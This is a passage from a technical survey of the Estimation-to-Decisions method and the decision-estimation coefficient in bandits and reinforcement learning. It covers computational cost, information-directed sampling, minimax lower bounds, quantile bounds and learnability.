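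Kirschner and colleagues tested this on two problems of that kind, which they describe as the first experiments with E2D. For each problem, they randomly drew the features of 10 decisions and the true weights once, then kept them fixed across 100 runs. The first problem had three dimensions and ran for 2,000 rounds. They compared Anytime-E2D with E2D tuned for 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, which corresponds to γ between about 3 and 8. Anytime-E2D had lower regret than the versions tuned for 200, 500 and 1,000 rounds.

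The second problem had 30 dimensions and 1,000 rounds, far below d⁴ = 810,000. Anytime-E2D also had lower regret here than all versions of E2D, UCB and posterior sampling. These results fit the theory, but each comes from a single small problem designed to contain a revealing decision.

### The cost of computing the rule

For a finite list of decisions and models, the minimax problem with a fixed γ is a linear program. The learner minimizes a number v subject to one constraint per model:

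Σ over π of p(π) · [ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ · D²( M(π), M̂ₜ(π) ) ] ≤ v.

With 100 decisions and 1,000 models, the program has 101 unknowns and a table of 100,000 coefficients, some of which change with every new estimate. Anytime-E2D also has to search over γ, because the problem is not convex in p and γ together. In experiments with linear feedback, Kirschner and colleagues ran 100 steps of a gradient-type method in every round and tried 50 values of γ within each step. They started each round from the previous round's solution, but no one has yet developed a method that updates the old distribution with little computation.

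| Problem | Way to compute a decision rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated arms | inverse gap weighting | one pass over the arms, plus a search for one number |
| Finite lists of decisions and models | linear program for each γ | number of decisions times number of models |
| Linear feedback | convex program for each γ | one unknown and one constraint per decision |
| Tabular reinforcement learning | linear programs for a policy cover | polynomial in states, actions and steps |
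| General model classes | no general method known | a search for the worst model |

The convex program avoids listing every model but still requires listing every decision. For the web page with 20 optional elements, it would have about a million unknowns, so an explicit construction is more practical.

With a neural network class, even the inner maximization over models is intractable. To evaluate a single distribution p, the learner would have to search all settings of the weights for the model that maximizes regret minus the penalty. It would also have to find each candidate model's best decision, which in reinforcement learning means solving a planning problem. The objective is not concave in the weights, so gradient ascent can stop at a model whose value is far below the maximum.

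Such a failure is more serious than an error in the outer minimization. A slightly suboptimal p only loosens the regret bound a little, but a learner that misses the worst model has no valid upper bound on the value at all. **A small DEC therefore guarantees that few rounds are enough, but says nothing about how long each round takes to compute.**

Researchers usually get around the inner maximization by replacing it with an upper bound that they can calculate. In partial monitoring, where the learner may not observe its own loss, Balagopalan and colleagues compare two actions by combining the feedback from all actions with suitable coefficients. If β is the largest coefficient and D is the estimated loss of p minus that of the best action, the value is at most

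D + (16β²/γ) · Σₐ 1/p(a).

The learner can evaluate this expression without searching over models. The ε-greedy rule keeps the expression at order 1/√γ, which leads to the T^(2/3) regret rate.

### Information-directed sampling

*Information-directed sampling* (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, makes the same trade-off without a parameter like γ. The learner starts with a prior over models and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each round it plays the distribution p that minimizes the *information ratio*

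Ψ(p) = ( expected regret of p )² / ( expected information gain of p ),

with both expectations taken over the current posterior. The information gain measures how much the next observation is likely to reveal about the model.

The total information the learner can gain is at most the entropy of the prior, which is log N for N equally likely models. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, expected regret is at most the square root of the product of the summed ratios and this total. If every ratio is at most a constant c, expected regret is at most √(c · T · log N).

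The ratio Ψ also bounds an E2D-style difference for every γ. If R is the expected regret and I is the information gain, then R = √(Ψ · I), so R − γ · I is at most Ψ/(4γ).

*Optimistic Information Directed Sampling*, by Gergely Neu, Matteo Papini and Ludovic Schwartz, works through an example from Russo and Van Roy. One of K ordinary actions has loss 0 and the others have loss 1. An extra action has a loss close to 1, and its exact value encodes the best action. For K = 1,000 and a uniform prior, every action has an expected regret of about 0.999. With squared Hellinger distance as the measure of information, the ratio is about 340 for an ordinary action and 0.52 for the extra one. IDS therefore plays the extra action once, learns the best action from its loss, and plays the best action from then on.

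These guarantees hold on average over the prior. A learner without a trustworthy prior cannot compute its expected regret, and a posterior built on an arbitrary prior may misstate the learner's uncertainty. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* replaces the ordinary posterior with one similar to the feel-good posterior, in which a parameter λ sets the bonus for models that predict low losses. The learner then minimizes either the information ratio under this posterior or an averaged DEC, which is the E2D objective with an average over the posterior in place of the maximum over models.

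### Is the worst case too cautious?

Neu and colleagues object to E2D's maximum over models because the adversary can still pick models that the data have already ruled out. Their example is a bandit in which all losses are uniform between 0 and 1, except that the best arm has a loss of exactly 0 with probability 2Δ. The first zero identifies the best arm. Their method explores uniformly until then, which takes K/(2Δ) rounds on average, and its total regret is about K/2. They argue that E2D may keep exploring after the first zero because of models that are no longer possible.

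The example supports the objection only when γ is small. After the first zero, playing the identified arm has no regret under the estimate. Under any other model it has regret Δ, but the squared Hellinger distance is at least 2Δ, so the penalty cancels the regret once γ reaches 1/2. Setting γ to optimize the regret bound usually gives a much larger value. The earlier game with the revealing decision supports the objection better, because most of E2D's regret in that game comes from playing the revealing decision after the estimate has become exact. By then, the optimistic posterior would have put no weight on the alternative models.

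One remedy within E2D is to shrink the set of models the adversary can pick from, as Option II of the original algorithm does. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) states that, for this to be safe without a prior, the set has to contain the true model throughout the run. Maintaining such a set for a large model class is also computationally difficult.

The main benefit that Neu and colleagues prove is an *instance-dependent* bound for contextual bandits, one that improves on easy problems. Let L* be an upper limit on the expected total loss of the best policy, K the number of actions and N the number of candidate models. The regret of their method is at most

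√( (2,500K + 540) · L* · log N ) + (1,250K + 270) · log N.

If the best policy never has any loss, this bound does not grow with T, but its constants are large. For K = 3 and N = 1,000, the second term alone is about 27,800, and E2D's worst-case bound with the exact bandit solution reaches that value only after about 56 million rounds. The proof also relies on a variant of inverse gap weighting that Foster and Krishnamurthy used in 2021 for a bound of the same kind, so an explicit rule based on estimated gaps can adapt to easy problems too.

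Foster and colleagues had objected that the information ratio is infinite in some hard problems where the DEC is finite. Neu and colleagues replied that this version of the ratio also takes a maximum over models, and that the squared ratio suits only problems with regret of order √T. For harder problems, Lattimore and György had proposed a ratio with a different power of the regret. Neu and colleagues expected their approach to extend beyond contextual bandits but had not proved an improvement over the DEC in any other setting.

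Their method does not remove the tuning problem either. The decision rule based on the ratio needs no γ, but the posterior needs λ, and its recommended value depends on T or L*. Schwartz, Flynn and Neu (2025), in *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling*, let λ change during the run, either on a fixed schedule or in response to the data. They study linear bandits with d features, of which only s affect the reward. Ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the actions cover the feature space, their regret is of order

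min{ √(s · d · T), (s · T)^(2/3) },

provided that each candidate model has an optimal action with at most s nonzero entries. Earlier methods without a prior achieved one of these rates or the other.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Schwartz and colleagues tested their method with 20, 40 and 100 features, 200 random actions and 1,000 rounds, repeating each test 10 times. The best baseline with 20 features was different from the best with 100, but the new method performed well in both cases. They could not compute the information ratio exactly, so they estimated it from approximate posterior samples. They did not test E2D, but they see being able to approximate the ratio as a practical advantage over it, since they know of no general way to approximate E2D's optimization problems.

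In 2026, Balagopalan and colleagues tested an E2D method with inverse gap weighting on a larger task. For each of 12,648 yes-or-no questions, the program either accepted a small language model's answer or queried a larger model. The cost of accepting an answer that differed from the larger model's was 1.8 to 3.3 times the cost of a query. Over 20 random orderings of the questions, the method had a lower average total cost than an older confidence-bound method at every cost level. With a nonlinear predictor, it also beat a method based on posterior sampling. A simple method that explores first, then commits, was competitive, which Balagopalan and colleagues attribute to the small number of questions relative to the 138 input features.

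The paper's theory gives a formula for the exploration parameter γ in terms of T and the oracle's error bound. Its experiments instead multiply γ by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 and report the best result for each cost level, with the competing methods tuned in the same way. A deployed system could not choose its multiplier this way because it would not know the results in advance.

Few experiments solve E2D's minimax problem numerically, and those that do are small. Most of the larger tests use explicit rules such as inverse gap weighting, so they provide little evidence of how well the general method would work on problems without a known explicit rule.

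## Lower bounds and the remaining gap

For a model class whose DEC is at most C/γ, E2D has regret of order √(C · T · Est). Lower bounds show how much of this regret is unavoidable. They establish that every algorithm, including those that never estimate a model, has high regret on at least one model in the class.

### The 2021 lower bound

Fix a reference model M̄ in 𝓜 and a γ of at least order √T. Call an alternative model *local* if its best mean reward exceeds that of M̄ by at most order γ/T. Foster and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a model in 𝓜 on which regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

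min{ dec_γ(local models, M̄) · T, γ }.

The bound holds for every choice of M̄ and γ, so the largest value over those choices applies. For any chosen δ, regret is at least this large with probability at least δ/2, after 15δ is subtracted from the DEC. A second version bounds expected regret, but it further restricts the alternatives to models under which every decision has nearly the same regret as under M̄. The constant in the first version is below 1/190,000, so the theorem describes how regret grows but not how large it is.

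The proof starts by running the algorithm on M̄. Let p be its average distribution over decisions in the T rounds. Since p is one of the distributions available in the minimax problem, some local alternative M satisfies

E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ] ≥ dec_γ + γ · E[ D²( M(π), M̄(π) ) ],

with π drawn from p. So p has high regret under M, by more than γ times the information it gathers about the difference between M and M̄.

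Now suppose M is the true model. The algorithm can depart from p only to the extent that its data look different from data generated by M̄, and the distance term measures that difference. Foster and colleagues show that changing the model from M̄ to M lowers the regret of the algorithm's play by at most about γ times the distance term, which leaves a regret of order dec_γ per round. This step requires M to be local, because otherwise even a rare change in behavior could earn much more reward.

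The alternative M depends on the algorithm. The classical two-point method uses two hard models fixed in advance, but in a bandit with many arms, an algorithm could focus on distinguishing those two.

### One better arm among many

In an example with 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, every arm is a fair coin under the reference model. Under the alternative Mᵢ, arm i gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and the others are still fair.

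On the reference model, the 100 arms share 10,000 plays, so some arm i gets at most 100 plays on average. Each play of arm i adds about 0.005 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data under the reference model and under Mᵢ, so the total is at most about 0.5. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is also at most about 0.5. Under Mᵢ, the algorithm therefore plays arm i at most 100 + 5,013 times on average. It loses 0.05 in each of the remaining rounds, which number at least 4,887 on average, so its expected regret is at least 244.

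The DEC gives the same rate for any A and T. If the gap is Δ, the squared Hellinger distance at the better arm is about Δ², and the learner can do no better than explore uniformly. The value of the game is then roughly

Δ − γ · Δ²/A,

which is A/(4γ) for Δ = A/(2γ). The alternatives are local only if this Δ is at most of order γ/T, so γ has to be at least of order √(AT). At that γ, both terms in the lower bound are of order √(AT), or 1,000 in the example. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate.

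### Linear value functions

The same method gives strong negative results in reinforcement learning. Suppose the learner knows d features of each state and action, and knows that the optimal value function Q is linear in them. To apply the DEC, take 𝓜 to be the set of all Markov decision processes with such a Q. Foster, Golowich and Han list a lower bound on regret of

min{ 2^Ω(d), 2^Ω(H) },

where Ω(d) stands for some constant times d, and H is again the number of steps. Until the number of episodes is exponential in d or in H, regret can therefore grow in proportion to T. Researchers had already proved hardness results of this kind by constructing special processes, and the DEC recovers them.

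A problem can be hard to explore even when only d numbers per step describe the optimal values Q. If the optimal state values V are also linear in known features, the problem is a bilinear class, and a polynomial number of episodes is enough. For deterministic processes with linear Q, the lower bound drops to order d.

### Where the two bounds differ

E2D's guarantee has nearly the same form as the lower bound. For finite classes, the best version from 2021 differs from it in three places:

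| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| How far an alternative's best reward may exceed the reference's | order γ/T | order γ · log \|𝓜\|/T + DEC + 1/γ |
| Reference models | members of 𝓜 | mixtures as well |
| Term that does not involve the DEC | γ | γ · log \|𝓜\| |

The upper bound in this table needs Option II of the algorithm. In round t, Option II keeps only the models M that satisfy

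Σ_{s<t} E[ D²( M(πₛ), M̂ₛ(πₛ) ) ] ≤ R²,

with πₛ drawn from pₛ, and the adversary in the minimax problem has to pick one of these. For M = M*, the sum is the estimation error so far. If R² is a high-probability bound on Est, the true model therefore stays in the set with high probability. The oracle's estimates also have to be mixtures of the surviving models.

In the game with the revealing decision, this restriction eventually makes the localized DEC zero, so the regret bound stops growing with T, unlike the bound for Option I. Each alternative has a best reward of 0.7, and the model in which all arms are equal has a best reward of 0.5. With γ = 20, the permitted excess eventually falls below 0.05. An alternative is then local only if the reference model's best reward is at least 0.65, which requires the reference to put a weight of at least 0.75 on one alternative. The learner can play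 that alternative's best arm, because under every other alternative the penalty exceeds the arm's regret of 0.2. For any other reference model, only the model with equal arms is local, and every ordinary arm is optimal under it.

Such cases seem to be rare. In all the bandit and reinforcement learning applications that Foster and colleagues know of, localization improves the bound only by logarithmic factors.

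Leaving mixtures out of the lower bound can weaken it much more. If the model with equal arms is removed from the bandit above, the class contains only M₁ to M_A. When the reference model is M₃, the learner can play arm 3. Under any other Mᵢ it loses Δ, but the squared Hellinger distance is at least Δ², and Δ − γΔ² is at most 1/(4γ). The DEC is then at most 1/(4γ) for every reference model in the class, whatever the gap and the number of arms, so the 2021 lower bound is at best of order √T. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, that is 100 instead of 1,000. An algorithm still has to find the better arm, so the problem is no easier, but the DEC reflects this difficulty only when the reference model can be outside the class.

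### A hard limit on information

Foster, Golowich and Han close both of these gaps by replacing the penalty with a constraint. Their *constrained DEC* at radius ε is

dec^c_ε(𝓜, M̄) = min over p, max over M, of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ] subject to E[ D²( M(π), M̄(π) ) ] ≤ ε²,

where M ranges over 𝓜 and M̄ itself. Taking the largest value over all mixtures M̄ gives dec^c_ε(𝓜). Under mild conditions, and up to logarithmic factors and terms of order √T or √(T · Est), they prove that the best achievable regret lies between

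T · dec^c_ε(𝓜) with ε ≈ √(1/T) and T · dec^c_ε(𝓜) with ε ≈ √(Est/T).

At the smaller radius, the total distance over T rounds is about 1, roughly the most two models can differ before an algorithm can reliably tell them apart. For A unrelated arms under uniform play, the constraint allows gaps up to Δ ≈ ε√A. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.01 and Δ is 0.1, so the lower bound is of order 1,000 without any explicit localization.

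The proof for a final recommendation allows reference models outside the class because it compares two alternatives with each other instead of comparing one alternative with M̄. It first picks M₁ close to M̄, then picks M₂, also close to M̄, so that the recommendations that are nearly optimal for M₁ have high regret under M₂. The algorithm cannot reliably distinguish M₁ from M₂ because both are close to M̄, so no recommendation rule does well on both. The proof uses M̄ only to show that M₁ and M₂ are hard to tell apart, so M̄ need not be in the class.

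For cumulative regret, the proof instead converts any algorithm with regret R on 𝓜 into one with regret of order R · log T on the class enlarged to include M̄. A lower bound for the larger class therefore implies one for 𝓜 that is smaller by a factor of order log T.

The constrained DEC requires the learner to account for its regret under M̄ itself, even when M̄ is not in the class. Without this requirement, the coefficient can be too small. Foster, Golowich and Han construct a class where the coefficient would be of order ε without it, suggesting regret of order √T, although the best achievable regret is of order T^(2/3). With the requirement, the coefficient is at least of order ε^(2/3), which gives the T^(2/3) rate.

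### Penalty against constraint

The constrained DEC is never much larger than the smallest value of dec_γ + γε² over γ, but it can be much smaller. In one example from Foster, Golowich and Han, every ordinary arm but one gives reward 1/2, and the best arm gives more. A revealing decision gives reward 0 and occasionally outputs the best arm. The sizes depend on the number of rounds T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, there are 10¹² arms, the revealing decision outputs the best arm with probability 0.001, and the best arm's lead is either 0.5 or about 0.03. The example also includes a reference model, which has no best arm and in which the revealing decision outputs an arm at random.

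If the learner plays the revealing decision with probability q, the squared Hellinger distance from any alternative is about 0.002q. For alternatives with a lead of 0.03, the penalty γ · 0.002q must reach about 0.03 to cancel their regret, so q must be about 16/γ. Exploration then adds about 8/γ of regret per round, or 8 million/γ over a million rounds. Balancing this total against γ · Est, with Est set to 1, gives a regret bound of about 5,600, or T^(5/8).

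With the hard limit, the learner only has to raise the distance above ε² = 0.000001. Setting q = 0.0005 does this and excludes all the alternatives, whatever their lead. Exploration adds about 250 to the regret over the million rounds, and in general the regret is of order √T. Localization doesn't fix the penalty version, because the models with a lead of 0.5 raise both the DEC and the excess permitted in the upper bound to more than 0.03.

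A constraint creates a new difficulty for the algorithm. An oracle guarantees a small *total* error, so in some rounds the estimate may be further than ε from the truth. The minimax problem then leaves out the true model, and its value says nothing about the learner's actual regret. Foster, Golowich and Han call this false exclusion. Their algorithm, E2D⁺, works in epochs of doubling length:

1. In the exploration phase, the learner solves the constrained problem in every round, using estimates from the hull of a current set of plausible models.
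2. In the refinement phase, it draws a few of those rounds at random and replays their distributions to collect fresh data.
3. It looks for a round whose original estimate agrees with a new estimate from the fresh data.
4. For the next epoch, it keeps only the models that are close to the new estimate under that round's distribution.

With a suitable ε, at least half of the exploration rounds have no false exclusion, so a logarithmic number of draws finds such a round with high probability. The retained set also ensures that, in the next epoch, the true optimal reward exceeds the estimated one by at most a small amount. If false exclusion happens in that epoch, the learner's true regret is therefore not much larger than its regret under the estimate, which the constrained problem keeps small.

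When only the final recommendation matters, the algorithm is simpler. It explores once, finds a round without false exclusion and uses that round's recommendation. The penalty and the constraint are also nearly equivalent for this goal, except in problems that allow rates faster than 1/√T.

### The estimation term

The constrained DEC leaves one gap, the factor Est inside the radius. Foster and colleagues compare lower bounds based on the DEC with the best possible rates in a table that ignores logarithmic factors and, for reinforcement learning, differences in the dependence on the horizon.

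| Problem | Lower bound from the DEC | Best possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| A unrelated arms | √(AT) | √(AT) |
| A arms, best arm leads by Δ | A/Δ | A/Δ |
| Lipschitz bandit, d dimensions | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |
| Tabular reinforcement learning | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) |
| Linear bandit, d features | √(dT) | d√T |
| Low-rank process, d known features | √(dT) | d√T |

For unrelated arms, the lower bound is tight, but the upper bound is too high. Even the sharper guarantee that replaces the model class with the set of decisions is too high by a factor of √(log A). For linear bandits on the unit ball, the lower bound is too low by a factor of √d, while the upper bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features and a million rounds, the lower bound is of order 10,000, but the best algorithm has regret of order 100,000.

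No formula that uses only the DEC and the size of the model class can give the best regret for every problem. For example, a bandit with d unrelated arms and a linear bandit on the d-dimensional ball both have a DEC of order d/γ and an estimation complexity of order d, up to logarithms, but their best regrets differ by a factor of √d. Foster and colleagues concluded that a full answer needs an additional measure of complexity.

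### Many hypotheses at once

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) traces the missing factor to the proof technique. The DEC bound generalizes Le Cam's two-point method, in which an algorithm fails because it can't tell two models apart. Proofs of the correct bound for linear bandits use Fano's or Assouad's method, which involve many models. A linear bandit algorithm needs order d²/ε² rounds to find a decision within ε of the best, but the DEC bound gives only d/ε². For d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 1,000 rounds.

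Fano's method uses m models such that no decision is good for two of them. If the true model is drawn uniformly from the m, an algorithm that ignores its data succeeds with probability at most 1/m, and to do much better it needs data that provide order log m information about the true model. This argument had not been applied to general interactive problems because the information depends on the algorithm's own choices and because, in many model classes, some decisions are reasonably good for several models.

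The *interactive Fano method* of Chen and colleagues replaces the strict separation by an average. Draw a model M from a prior μ, and draw an outcome X, the whole record of decisions and observations, from a fixed distribution Q that doesn't depend on M. Let ρ be the probability that this "ghost" outcome has a loss below Δ under M. It measures success by luck. Then a real algorithm has a loss of at least Δ with probability at least δ whenever

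average divergence of its data from Q < divergence between coins with success probabilities 1 − δ and ρ.

For an algorithm to succeed with probability 3/4, the required Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.13 if it would succeed by chance half of the time, but about 4.6 if it would succeed by chance once in 1,000 tries. Two-point arguments miss this kind of added difficulty from estimation. With suitable choices of prior, reference distribution and divergence, the theorem recovers the methods of Le Cam, Assouad and Fano as well as the DEC lower bounds.

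Chen and colleagues use it to derive bounds based on a *fractional covering number*, which measures how hard it is to identify a near-optimal decision. For convex model classes, the upper and lower bounds match up to polynomial factors. The fractional covering number also characterizes which stochastic bandit problems an algorithm can solve in finitely many rounds, whatever the structure of the rewards, but the upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds can differ exponentially. For model classes that aren't convex, such as most of those in reinforcement learning, these results leave the role of Est unsettled.

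### How bad the unlucky runs must be

More recent lower bounds concern the tail of the regret distribution. An average can be low even when rare runs have very high losses, which matter in safety-critical uses. *Risk Level Dependent Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2025) studies the *minimax quantile*, the smallest number r such that some algorithm keeps its loss at or below r with probability 1 − δ on every model. It adapts the Fano and Le Cam methods to this quantity and keeps the dependence on δ explicit.

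For two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, the argument is short. Let arm 1 lead by g in one model and arm 2 lead by g in the other. Whatever the algorithm plays, its regrets under the two models add up to gT, so one of them is at least gT/2. The divergence between the two models' data is g²T/2. Choosing the largest g that still leaves the models confusable gives a minimax quantile of at least

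√( (T/2) · log( 1/(4δ(1 − δ)) ) ).

Over 10,000 rounds, every algorithm therefore has a model on which the 90% quantile of its regret is at least about 71. The lower bound rises to 127 for the 99% quantile and 166 for the 99.9% quantile. This √(T · log(1/δ)) growth matches E2D's high-probability guarantee, in which log(1/δ) enters through the bound on Est. Multiplying a quantile bound by δ also gives a lower bound on expected regret, but a weak one.

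Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* bounds the tail risk averaged over a prior instead of the risk on the worst model. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* derives worst-case quantile bounds from the Fano and Le Cam methods without using the DEC. Both refine what is known about rare failures, which is a separate issue from the estimation factor.

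### What "learnable" means

Foster and colleagues also use their bounds to say which problems are learnable at all. Here, a class is learnable if some algorithm has worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T^p for some p below 1. Their theorem has two halves:

- If the DEC shrinks faster than some power γ^(−ρ) with ρ > 0, the class is learnable.
- If the DEC shrinks more slowly than every such power, it is not.

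The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, bounded outcome densities and at least one model under which all decisions are equally good. The original version also requires 𝓜 to be convex, but the 2023 results remove that condition. Only the first half of the theorem needs the further assumption that the estimation complexity of the class grows more slowly than T.

The first half needs this assumption because a small DEC does not guarantee low regret when the class is too rich to estimate. Suppose a program labels photographs as 0 or 1, never sees the same photograph twice, and is shown the correct label after each guess. The class contains every possible assignment of labels. Full feedback makes exploration unnecessary, so the DEC is of order 1/γ. But if the labels are assigned at random, past labels don't help predict the next one, so the program errs half of the time and its regret is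 T/2.

Learnability in this sense is also a very weak requirement. Even ReLU bandits are learnable in any fixed dimension, because their reward functions are Lipschitz, but in 100 dimensions the Lipschitz regret bound is only of order T^0.99.
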